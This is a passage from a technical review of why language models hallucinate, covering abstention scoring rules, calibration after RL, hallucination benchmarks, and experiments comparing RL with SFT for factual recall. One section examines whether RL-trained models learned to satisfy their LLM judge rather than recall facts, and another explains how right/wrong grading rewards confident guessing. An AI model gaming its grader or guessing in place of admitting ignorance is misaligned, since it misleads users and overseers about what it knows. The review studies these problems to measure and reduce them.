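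Trainers can estimate what a model knows, but this takes a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model runs to classify their dataset. Recall Rewrite needs ten answers for every claim and a capable teacher, so using it on an SFT dataset the size of Tülu 3's would also be computationally demanding.

### When a guess pays

Invented answers originate in pretraining, before SFT. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that a well-calibrated pretrained model must make some errors even if its training text contains none. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could in principle remove these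 errors by teaching the model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because developers score models in a way that rewards guessing.

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, the expected score from answering is

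$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) - (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p - t$. Answering therefore beats abstaining exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$.

For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, but its formula yields 3.) At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points, so the model should answer. At 70%, it is $0.7 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$, so the model should abstain. At 75%, answering breaks even.

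Ordinary right/wrong grading corresponds to $t = 0$. A wrong answer then scores the same as an abstention, so answering raises the model's expected score even if it has only a 1% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine use right/wrong grading and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still score an admission of ignorance below an answer with some errors.

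The penalty for errors can reverse the ranking of Gekhman and colleagues' two models. Under right/wrong grading, the model that always answers scores 43.0 points per 100 questions and the abstaining model scores 36.3. With a threshold of 50%, where each error loses 1 point, the first scores −14 and the abstaining model scores +14. The abstaining model is ahead at any threshold above about 16%. At 75%, however, the model that always answers scores −128 and the abstaining model scores −31, so a model that declined every question would beat both with a score of zero. The abstaining model still answers too many questions for a threshold this strict, because it is right on only 62% of those it attempts. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues want each question to include its threshold, so that one model can adapt to different penalties. The speaker in a talk on their paper, also called *Why Language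 Models Hallucinate*, calls this ability "behavioral calibration".

The same rule applies to rewards during training. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a made-up answer never scores worse than an abstention and occasionally scores better. Goldberg expects reinforcement learning to discourage invention because made-up answers will mostly get bad scores, but with this reward abstentions get bad scores too.

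GRPO compares several answers to the same question. Suppose a model produces 15 wrong answers and one "I don't know". With a right/wrong reward, all 16 score zero and the model learns nothing. If wrong answers score −1 instead, the abstention gets an advantage of +3.9 and becomes more likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, with no abstention, the penalty makes no difference because the rewards are again equal. To address this, Goldberg suggested first using SFT to teach the model to say "I don't know" sometimes, then using reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so.

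### What reinforcement learning has done in practice

Early evidence suggested that RLHF made a model's confidence less reliable. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. In OpenAI's GPT-4 report, the pretrained model was almost perfectly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after training with PPO. Here too, the report gives no figure for an SFT checkpoint, so SFT may have caused some of the change.

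A simple calculation shows why rewards can have this effect. Suppose option A is right for 70% of a group of questions that the model can't tell apart, option B is right for the rest, and the model gives A a probability of $q$. The pretraining loss is lowest at $q = 0.7$. If each right answer earns a reward of 1, the average reward is $0.7q + 0.3(1-q)$, which is highest at $q = 1$. The model then chooses A with full confidence, although A is right only 70% of the time. A KL penalty limits how far $q$ moves towards 1. GPT-4's reward came partly from human preferences, which can also favour confident answers, so the calculation illustrates only one possible cause.

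Reasoning models, which get much of their training from rewards for correct answers, also tended to guess more in 2025. According to OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, o3 answered 59% of a set of questions about people correctly, up from 47% for the older o1, but its hallucination rate was 33%, up from 16%. OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall. The two models differed in many ways, so these figures don't show that reinforcement learning was the cause.

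*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) found that standard reinforcement learning reduced models' refusal rates by more than 80%, and that the models confidently answered mathematics problems that lacked the information needed to solve them. When unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training data, the models recovered much of their ability to refuse, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. The experiment tested reasoning about incomplete problems rather than factual recall, but the incentive to guess is the same in both.

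*TruthRL* (2025) changed the reward for factual questions to +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong one, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 50%. It reports that this led to 28.9% fewer hallucinations than the same kind of reinforcement learning with a right/wrong reward. This result shows the value of the better reward but doesn't compare reinforcement learning with SFT. *KnowRL* (2025) checks the model's written reasoning against an outside source of knowledge and includes the result in the reward.

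Such rewards need a way to check answers. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, considers both human experts and language models with web search too slow and costly for checking long answers. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) instead base the reward on the model's internal features, some of which track whether a claim is factual. They use these features to identify doubtful claims and to train the model to correct them. If the features remain informative after training, they may still indicate what the model knows even if its stated confidence has become unreliable.

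### Hallucination rates in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests recall and abstention together on difficult questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The company, which compares AI models, defines the hallucination rate as

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}$$

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or declined. A model that gets 90 questions right and 10 wrong, without declining any, has a hallucination rate of 100%, although only 10% of its answers are wrong. The test also reports a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Answering raises this score on average only when the chance of being right is above 50%, the same threshold as before.

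Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must get about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong. Claude recalls more facts but makes over four times as many errors. If each error subtracted 3 points instead of 1, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 and Claude about 2. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

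A model can get more answers right simply by guessing more often. On the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Claude Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). Per 100 questions, the newer model gave about 1.8 more right answers and about 1.8 more wrong ones, so its net score was unchanged.

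A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much, either. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the earlier version, 1%. When it couldn't give a right answer, it hardly ever gave a wrong one.

The best models have improved quickly by this measure. When the company launched *AA-Omniscience* in November 2025, the highest net score was 4.8 and only three models scored above zero. The leading model's score of 54 comes from the newer version, which is harder because the company removed questions that had become too easy.

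Like the WikiProfile results, these scores come from finished models, so they can't show which training stage produced Gemini's restraint or Claude's guesses. The models also differ in size, and Artificial Analysis (2026) finds that accuracy generally rises with size among open-weight models.

Developers now have a stronger reason to train models to abstain than when Kalai and colleagues examined the benchmarks. Artificial Analysis's widely cited overall ranking gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucinations on it, according to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*. With these weights, a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results would raise its score by attempting another question only if it had more than about a 58% chance of being right.

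## Does rewarding correct answers improve recall more than supervised training on the same questions?

Three sets of experiments compare SFT with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, using the same factual questions for both. None uses human feedback. All start from released models that had already been through SFT and other post-training, so "SFT" here means additional SFT. Reinforcement learning raised recall more than SFT did in all three, but the results support conflicting explanations.

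### One-step questions, answered directly

Yang and colleagues ran the largest of the three comparisons. They told every copy of a model to answer with a single name or phrase, without reasoning. The training sets had 10,000 questions each from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, 5,000 from PopQA and 2,000 from SimpleQA. They removed test questions about facts in the training set, which left 3,300 of the 3,610 for Natural Questions.

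The SFT copy learned from the reference answers. For DPO, the preferred answer was the reference and the rejected one was the wrong answer the model gave most often in 16 samples. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model answered each question five times, trained on one of its correct answers, and repeated this for up to 15 rounds. Reinforcement learning used GRPO, also with five answers per question, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged which were correct.

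| Model and test | Start | SFT | DPO | Rejection sampling | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 30.2 | 29.5 | 30.5 | 36.7 | 46.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 63.5 | 62.4 | 64.4 | 65.2 | 69.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PopQA | 23.5 | 29.5 | 24.5 | 27.8 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B, Natural Questions | 22.8 | 25.4 | 23.1 | 25.3 | 36.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B, TriviaQA | 54.9 | 57.7 | 55.6 | 59.6 | 65.9 |
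| OLMo 2 7B, PopQA | 21.1 | 25.7 | 21.3 | 25.9 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Natural Questions | 21.4 | 23.7 | 22.9 | 27.0 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 49.4 | 51.8 | 52.4 | 53.7 | 59.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, PopQA | 17.0 | 22.1 | 17.8 | 21.2 | 22.3 |

Averaged over the nine rows, reinforcement learning added 10.1 points, rejection sampling 4.3, SFT 2.7 and DPO 1.0.

Reinforcement learning's lead over SFT depends heavily on the dataset. It averages 13 points on Natural Questions and 8 on TriviaQA, but only 1.3 on PopQA, where SFT achieved about 80% of reinforcement learning's gain. PopQA's questions follow templates, so an SFT model can learn from the training set what kind of answer each template needs, which helps even when the test asks about different facts. The questions in Natural Questions are real Google searches, which are much less regular.

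SFT was also at a disadvantage because some of its reference answers must have been new to the model. Gekhman and colleagues showed that prolonged training on new facts lowers accuracy on others. The SFT copies quickly learned their training questions, but their test scores barely moved. The paper describes its DPO and rejection-sampling runs in detail but not its SFT run, so it is hard to judge how much a shorter run or better-chosen examples would have helped.

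Reinforcement learning also improved recall in larger models. On Natural Questions, Qwen2.5 rose from 25.2% to 41.9% at 14 billion parameters, from 27.9% to 42.1% at 32 billion and from 34.6% to 49.6% at 72 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 34.1% after reinforcement learning, nearly matching the 72-billion-parameter model before it was trained this way. There were no SFT versions of the larger models for comparison. Replacing GRPO with PPO changed the smaller models' results by less than two points. Using extra computation at test time, either by taking the most common of 32 answers or by asking the original model to reason first, gained less than reinforcement learning in all nine combinations of model and test.

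SimpleQA was the exception. The models started with very low scores on it, and no method changed any model's score by as much as a point. If a model gets a question right one time in 100, about 95% of groups of five samples will contain no correct answer, and those groups give GRPO no training signal.

### Did the models learn to please the judge?

The same Qwen model gave the rewards and graded the tests, so reinforcement learning could have taught the models to write answers that this grader tends to accept. Yang and colleagues compared its grades with human grades on 100 answers from each stage.

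| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct according to people | 56 | 64 |
| Correct according to the judge | 45 | 59 |
| Judge rejected a correct answer | 11 | 5 |
| Judge accepted a wrong answer | 0 | 0 |

People considered 36 of the answers given after training to be wrong, and the judge accepted none of them. With so few cases, the judge's true rate of false acceptance could still be as high as 8%, but even that would explain less than 5 of the 16 points that Llama gained on Natural Questions.

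The judge's other error, rejecting correct answers, matters more. It rejected about 20% of them before training and 8% afterwards, which suggests that training made correct answers easier to recognise. In this sample the judge recorded a gain of 14 points and people recorded 8, although 100 answers per stage are too few to measure the gain itself. If the same error rates held for Llama on Natural Questions, its true gain would be about 12.8 points instead of 16.2, and clearer phrasing would account for about a fifth of the measured improvement.

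However, phrasing doesn't explain the lead over SFT well, because the SFT copy trained directly on the reference answers and so had the best chance to learn their wording.

Yang and colleagues also trained models with an exact-match reward. Llama reached 32.1% on Natural Questions with this reward, compared with 46.4% when the judge gave the rewards. OLMo reached 24.2% instead of 36.9%, and Qwen 25.1% instead of 34.1%. This suggests that wording is not the main source of the gain, because an exact-match reward pushes a model towards the reference wording more strongly than a judge does.

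The same result is weaker evidence that the judge is reliable. The large gains appeared only when the same model both rewarded and marked the answers, which is also what we would expect if the trained model had learned to satisfy the judge without recalling more facts. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to exact match giving zero to many correct answers, which leaves too few rewards to learn from.

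Another experiment shows that factual scores can rise without a language model as judge. In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) rewarded answers that matched a reference or a listed alternative, and added a smaller reward for sentences whose subject and object often appear together in Wikipedia. Accuracy rose for all six models on all five tests, by an average of 9.4 points on Natural Questions and 8.1 on PopQA. Accuracy on SimpleQA rose by 2.3 points. The models reasoned in writing and trained on easier questions than SimpleQA's, which may be why they improved where Yang and colleagues' models did not. Fan and colleagues compared their method only with other kinds of reinforcement learning, not with SFT.

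In Yang and colleagues' transfer tests, training on one dataset raised accuracy on the others in almost every combination, except those involving SimpleQA, even with overlapping facts removed. This rules out another explanation, that the models merely learned the style of one dataset. The same judge marked these tests, so the models could still have learned a trick that works on the judge across datasets. But such a trick would have to make the judge accept wrong answers, and the human check found no cases of this. Most of the gain therefore looks like better recall.

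### Format in a reasoning model

Answer format mattered much more in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on TriviaQA. The model wrote out its reasoning and then its answer. An exact match with the reference answer earned 1 point and a longer answer containing it earned half a point, so reinforcement learning rewarded brevity as well as correctness. A response with no answer tag lost a tenth of a point.

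For the SFT comparison, the researchers sampled reasoning from the starting model and fine-tuned it on 40,000 samples that led to a correct answer. They scored each model by exact match and by a looser method, in which another model extracts the single answer from a reply and a program checks whether that answer contains the reference.

| Test and scoring | Start | SFT on own correct reasoning | RL |
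|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, exact match | 36.5 | 38.8 | 63.6 |
| TriviaQA, extracted answer | 60.1 | 63.8 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions, exact match | 6.0 | 6.1 | 18.2 |
| Natural Questions, extracted answer | 30.7 | 31.5 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA, exact match | 7.5 | 7.3 | 17.0 |
| HotpotQA, extracted answer | 25.5 | 26.0 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA, exact match | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| SimpleQA, extracted answer | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

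On TriviaQA, reinforcement learning raised the exact-match score by 27.1 points, but 17.2 of those points, or nearly two thirds, came from putting answers in the expected form. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, format accounted for more than three quarters of the gain.

Reinforcement learning still beat SFT on the looser measure, by 6.2 points on TriviaQA. Its lead was smaller on tests the model hadn't trained for: 3.4 points on Natural Questions, 1.6 on HotpotQA and 0.1 on SimpleQA.

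The researchers also tried ordinary SFT on the reference answers, with a stock phrase in place of the reasoning. Recall on TriviaQA fell to about 26% under all three settings. Losing the ability to reason can't explain the whole fall, since the untrained model scored 45.2% with its reasoning switched off. Comparing this 26% with the 70% from reinforcement learning would greatly exaggerate the general advantage of rewards, because ordinary SFT caused no such drop in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Ordinary SFT probably works better on a model that already answers directly than on one trained to reason first.

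A model may also score low after SFT on facts it can still recall. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice medical questions, and its exact-match score on TriviaQA fell from 65.0% to 44.0%. Among 300 questions that the model had answered correctly only before SFT, 77.3% of the new failures were wordy or badly formatted answers. When shown four solved examples, the model answered 90% of the 300 correctly. Comparisons of recall between SFT and RL models should therefore give both models a few solved examples or use a scorer that ignores format.

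The GPT-OSS model's written reasoning grew from an average of 94 tokens to 107 with training, but it didn't obviously improve. In many of the newly correct cases, the model named the right answer sooner. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the starting model mentioned Rabindranath Tagore and then answered "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model immediately named Rudyard Kipling.

### Recalling facts of a different kind

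In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) separated the training facts from the test facts more sharply. For 5,000 PopQA questions, they counted how often each subject appeared near its answer in Dolma, a large public pretraining corpus. They used these counts to estimate which facts a model had probably seen, because the tested models' pretraining data is not public.

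The training set had 731 questions whose subject and answer never appeared together, and the test set had 208 whose subject and answer appeared together more than 100 times. Qwen3 8B had failed every question in both sets three times. The model trained on questions about directors, screenwriters, genres, producers and authors, and was tested on different relationships, including composers, parents and capitals.

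The model answered 21 of 208 test questions correctly (10.1%) after reinforcement learning, and 2 of 208 (0.96%) after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same training questions. A larger Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters reached 7.05% with reinforcement learning and 0.64% with SFT. The models can't have learned the test answers from the training questions, so the extra correct answers probably came from facts they had already stored.

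The starting score of 0% is partly due to how Zhang and colleagues chose the questions. A model that gets a question right one time in ten will still fail it three times in a row 73% of the time, so the model might have answered some test questions correctly on a fourth try without any training. This affects all the methods equally and doesn't explain why reinforcement learning did better than SFT. But because the test includes only questions the model failed before training, it can't show whether training made the model forget facts it used to recall.

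The comparison also favoured reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues chose the learning rate in short reinforcement learning runs and kept it for SFT. They also deliberately chose SFT examples containing facts the model had probably never seen, which are the examples least likely to help it. The reward was lenient, since a reply earned full marks if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in it. If the test used the same rule, some of the gain could come from replies that named several possible answers.

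The same paper also tests how models search hierarchies such as medical codes, which is a different ability from recalling a single fact.

### Fresh samples or negative feedback?

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in at least two ways. The model learns from answers it has just produced, and from its wrong answers as well as its right ones. Yang and colleagues credit the combination because rejection sampling, which uses the model's own answers but discards the wrong ones, did less well, and DPO, which uses wrong answers but doesn't replace them with new ones during training, hardly helped.

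Zhang and colleagues reach a different conclusion from a finer set of comparisons. The table shows Qwen3 8B's accuracy on the 208 test questions.

| Training | How often the model produced new answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on reference answers | never | 0.96% |
| Rejection sampling | once, before training | 2.40% |
| Rejection sampling | for every batch | 9.62% |
| GRPO | once, before training | 3.37% |
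| GRPO | once per pass through the data | 7.69% |
| GRPO | before every update | 10.1% |

Fresh answers made a large difference to both GRPO and rejection sampling. With fresh answers, GRPO beat rejection sampling by only one question, so negative feedback made almost no difference.

The two teams used different versions of rejection sampling. Yang and colleagues generated new answers once per pass through as many as 10,000 questions and kept one correct answer per question. Zhang and colleagues generated new answers for every batch and kept all the correct ones. Some of what Yang and colleagues attribute to missing negative feedback could therefore come from stale answers. Instability may also have contributed, since their rejection-sampling run on Llama collapsed after an early peak.

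The training questions also differed. Yang and colleagues included many questions that the model already answered correctly. Rejection sampling keeps training on those, while GRPO gives most weight to rare correct answers. Zhang and colleagues used only questions the model had failed three times, so nearly every correct answer their rejection sampling kept was a rare one. This could explain why rejection sampling and GRPO performed alike in their experiment.

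The two studies' results may conflict less than their conclusions. Zhang and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for GRPO's lead runs from −3.9 to +4.8 points, so GRPO could still have a substantial advantage. On PopQA, which both teams used, Yang and colleagues' rejection sampling achieved about 68% of the gain from reinforcement learning. The same ratio in Zhang and colleagues' experiment would give GRPO a lead of about 3.3 points, which is within the interval. Rejection sampling fell further short on Natural Questions, where it achieved only about a third of the gain, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test that dataset.

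Evidence from outside factual recall is also divided. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with rejection sampling on an artificial counting task with one checkable answer per problem. GRPO scored 77.8% and rejection sampling 66.9%, even though Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings for rejection sampling and only one for GRPO. Refreshing the samples in three rounds raised rejection sampling to 70.1%, closing about 30% of the gap. GRPO refreshed its samples 300 times, so the rest of the gap could come from more frequent refreshing or from negative feedback. Limiting rejection sampling to problems the model solved only some of the time did not help, which is evidence against the idea that GRPO scores higher only because it skips problems that are too easy or too hard.

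*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that a simple method trained only on correct answers matched or beat PPO and iterative DPO on reasoning tasks. *RL's Razor* (2025) measures forgetting rather than recall, and it attributes RL's advantage there to fresh samples from the model, not to negative feedback.

The evidence for fresh sampling is therefore much stronger than the evidence for negative feedback. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of the model's own correct answers produced only small gains in both the GPT-OSS experiment and the one by Zhang and colleagues, and replacing those answers with newly sampled ones helped in every experiment that tested it. To test negative feedback directly, researchers could run GRPO on Natural Questions with and without the updates from wrong answers, keeping everything else the same.

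### Reinforcement learning after a single round of SFT

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, come closer to a comparison with SFT alone. In one experiment, they continued pretraining six Qwen and OLMo models on a set of stories and articles. They then used SFT and GRPO in turn on the same 3,609 questions about those texts, and tested the models on 1,000 other questions without showing them the texts.

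Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by an average of 8.9 points over the SFT checkpoints. Qwen3 4B, for example, went from 42.7% to 54.2%. The comparison did not include checkpoints given an equal amount of extra SFT, so more training on the same questions may explain some of the rise.

The questions were also multiple-choice, so the models may have become better at eliminating options rather than at recalling the stories. Continued pretraining had made the models much better at reproducing the texts word for word but had hardly changed their scores on the questions. Either the models couldn't yet use what they had stored, or the questions depend largely on something other than memory.

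In a second experiment, the same researchers used GRPO to train models on TriviaQA, mostly starting from finished reasoning models. The average gain was 3.2 points, ranging from 0.9 for Qwen3 4B to 5.7 for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Yang and colleagues' models gained 6 to 11 points on TriviaQA without written reasoning. Models that already reason before answering may have less to gain, but the second experiment also used about a third as many questions and far fewer passes through them.

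### False statements on the way to a right answer

When a model reasons in writing, rewarding only the final answer makes every part of a correctly answered reply more likely, including any wrong guesses. In one GPT-OSS example, the trained model placed a Mexican dam in Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia before correctly answering "Mexico".

Atmakuru and Goyal found that 27–55% of the reasoning sentences in samples of correct replies contained a false statement. They turned false statements from rewarded replies into multiple-choice questions, with the falsehood as one of four options, and tested each model before and after the relevant update. The models chose the falsehood 4.8 percentage points more often afterwards, compared with 0.2 points for false statements from questions outside the training set. The increase was just as large for falsehoods that the model had retracted in the same reply.

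The researchers checked 200 questions by hand and found that the options in 39 of them happened to include the true answer. On those 39, the model chose the truth 27 times before training and 15 times after one pass, while its choices of the falsehood rose from 8 to 14. Models also became 7.2 points less likely to choose "None of the above" when it was the correct option.

The multiple-choice test shows that a model can improve on the questions it trains on while becoming less accurate about other facts it mentions while answering, but not how often it would state these falsehoods unprompted in ordinary use. The effect was strongest for the hardest questions, perhaps because GRPO gives rare correct replies the most weight. A mild KL penalty reduced the effect by only about half a point. Training a model to answer directly, as Yang and colleagues did, should largely avoid the problem, because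 the rewarded text contains little besides the answer.

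## Does reinforcement learning add facts or make stored facts easier to reach?

The gains on facts outside the training questions suggest that rewarding correct answers mostly makes stored facts easier to reach. The mathematics of the training objective gives some reason to expect this but leaves much unexplained.

### What a reward does to each answer

For a single question, the RLHF objective is

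$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ are the probabilities of answer $y$ before and after training, and $r(y)$ is its reward. To see why the best possible model multiplies each old probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales, call the rescaled distribution $\pi^*$:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

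Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta\log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)\big) + \beta\log Z$. Putting this into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is $\pi^*$. Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on this result, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves it with calculus.

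If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a starting probability $p$ of answering correctly becomes

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the multiplier is $e^2$, or about 7.4, and the new probability is $0.74/(0.74+0.9)$, or about 45%.

| Correct before training | After, $\beta = 0.5$ | After, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
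| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 96% |
| 1% | 7% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 45% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 88% | over 99.9% |

A language model gives every possible string of tokens some probability, however tiny, so the top row, where an answer starts at zero probability, never strictly applies. This weakens the usual argument that reinforcement learning can't add facts, which is that a probability of zero can't be raised by multiplying it. Yang and colleagues also used a very weak penalty, $\beta = 0.001$, which makes the multiplier $e^{1000}$, a number with 435 digits. The theoretical optimum would then answer practically every training question correctly.

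Real training falls far short of that optimum because it can reward a correct answer only when the model samples one. Yang and colleagues sampled five answers per question in each of eight passes through the data, giving the model 40 chances at each question.

Reinforcement learning can add a fact if the answer is easy to guess. A model that guesses at random which of ten countries a town is in will name the right one about once in ten tries, and the reward will then teach it the answer. If it had to guess an author from a million plausible names, 40 tries would almost never produce the right one.

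The formula also treats each question separately, so it can't predict how much the model will improve on test questions. Since the model receives no rewards for those questions, any improvement on them must come from changes to weights that it uses for many questions.

### How often the right answer appeared before training

Yang and colleagues took the test questions that each starting model got wrong with *greedy decoding*, which chooses the most probable token at every step. They grouped these questions by accessibility, the number of correct answers in 128 samples from the starting model. After reinforcement learning, they checked which of these questions the model answered correctly with greedy decoding.

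On Natural Questions, the trained models repaired about 84% of the failures where at least 65 of the 128 earlier answers had been correct, about 52% where 9 to 16 had been correct, and even 6–13% where none had been. TriviaQA showed the same pattern.

Even a model that gives the right name 0.5% of the time has about a 53% chance of not giving it in any of the 128 samples. Some repairs may reflect clearer wording rather than better recall. Repair rates leave out questions that the model used to get right and now gets wrong, but overall scores rose, so repairs outnumbered losses.

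The pass@k results, which cover all the test questions, support the same interpretation. After training, one or two samples found the correct answer about as often as 16 or 32 samples had before. The trained models kept a clear lead up to about 64 samples, but the gap was much narrower by 256. We would expect this if training mostly made unlikely correct answers more likely. A name with a 1% chance of appearing in each sample has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 256 samples. Raising its chance per sample to 45% greatly improves accuracy on the first try, but only raises the chance of finding it within 256 samples from 92% to nearly 100%. If training had added facts the model lacked, the gap would have persisted.

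Lucky guesses can also narrow the gap on questions with few possible answers, but they don't easily explain why the trained model puts the right answer first.

Yang and colleagues drew from 8 to 64 samples from the starting model and took the most common answer, but this helped little at any number of samples. If the model's most likely answer is a wrong name, drawing more samples only makes that name more likely to be chosen.

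### Why the hardest training questions helped most

Yang and colleagues also sorted the training questions by how many of 128 earlier answers were correct, then trained separate models on groups of equal size. They left out questions with one or two correct answers because these are hard to tell apart from questions with none. The table shows each group's gain as a fraction of the gain from the full training set, averaged over three models and two datasets.

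| Training questions | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| No correct answers in 128 | 83% |
| 3–64 correct | 70% |
| 65 or more correct | 31% |
| No correct answers, plus 3–64 correct | about 100% |

Questions that the model got wrong in all 128 attempts before training made up only about 18% of the full training set. The models still learned from them, although GRPO provides no training signal when every answer in a group is wrong, because a model can occasionally answer such a question correctly during training. If its chance of a correct answer is 0.5%, it will answer about 18% of such questions correctly at least once in 40 tries, even if it doesn't improve in the meantime. Each correct answer makes later ones more likely. Consistent with this, the average reward on these questions started extremely low and then rose steadily.

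GRPO also gives extra weight to rare correct answers, and the model learns nothing from a question when all five of its answers are correct. That happens 77% of the time for a question it answers correctly 95% of the time.

This seems to conflict with Ghosal and colleagues' finding that SFT on obscure facts makes recall worse. The results may differ because the two methods train on different facts. SFT trains on every reference answer, whether or not the model has stored the fact. When the questions are very hard, GRPO trains mostly on facts the model can only just recall, plus some lucky guesses. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

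Training on very hard questions doesn't always help. Training on SimpleQA, for instance, had almost no effect. When a model gives no correct answers in 128 attempts, it might have a 0.5% chance of giving the right name on each attempt, a one-in-a-billion chance, or no stored fact to recall. Natural Questions apparently contains many more questions of the first kind than SimpleQA does.

### What changes inside the model

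If later training mainly affects access to facts, the parts of a model that store them should change less than the parts that process questions. Zhang and colleagues tested this in Qwen2.5 32B. They wrote a question and a true statement about each of 100 medical procedure codes. For code 87.15, for example, they asked what it describes and stated that it describes a contrast radiogram of the sinus. At each layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*. The researchers compared the last token's hidden states in the pretrained model with those in three later versions.

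Zhang and colleagues measured *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The instruct version's average similarity to the pretrained model was 0.966 for questions and 0.976 for statements. For a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained with SFT on that model's answers), the figures were 0.808 and 0.892. Questions shifted more than statements in every version. They conclude that later training changes how models process questions and leaves stored facts largely intact.

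This is weak evidence about storage. Because the statement contains the answer, the model's representation of it can stay much the same whether or not the model has stored the fact. The team used no false statements for comparison. The model also prepares its reply at the last token of each question, so a shift there could reflect a new answering style.

Cosine similarity also doesn't show whether a change matters. At a similarity of 0.966, the part of the new hidden state perpendicular to the old one is about 26% as long as the whole, which could be enough to change the answer. A large change may also matter little. When asked for direct answers on a multiple-choice test of medical codes, the distilled version scored 37.5% and the instruct version 37.9%, despite their very different similarities. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, as Zhang and colleagues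 point out, because all the versions are released models with mixed training histories.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested which hidden states affect a model's verdict on whether a statement is true. The researchers gave a model a true statement, such as that Paris is in France, and saved its hidden states. They then gave it a false one, that Seattle is in France, but replaced the hidden state at one layer and token with the saved version. If the model's verdict moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", that layer and token carried information that affected the verdict. Repeating this for every layer and token maps where the model uses the fact.

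For Llama 3.1 8B, the maps of the pretrained and instruct models correlated at 0.98 to 0.998 across seven sets of statements. The maps of the pretrained model and the Tülu 3 SFT model were about equally close. These figures probably overstate the agreement, because the researchers set all values in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps, which makes positions that hardly matter in either model match perfectly. The maps also show only where a model uses facts, so two models could store different facts in the same layers and still have similar maps.

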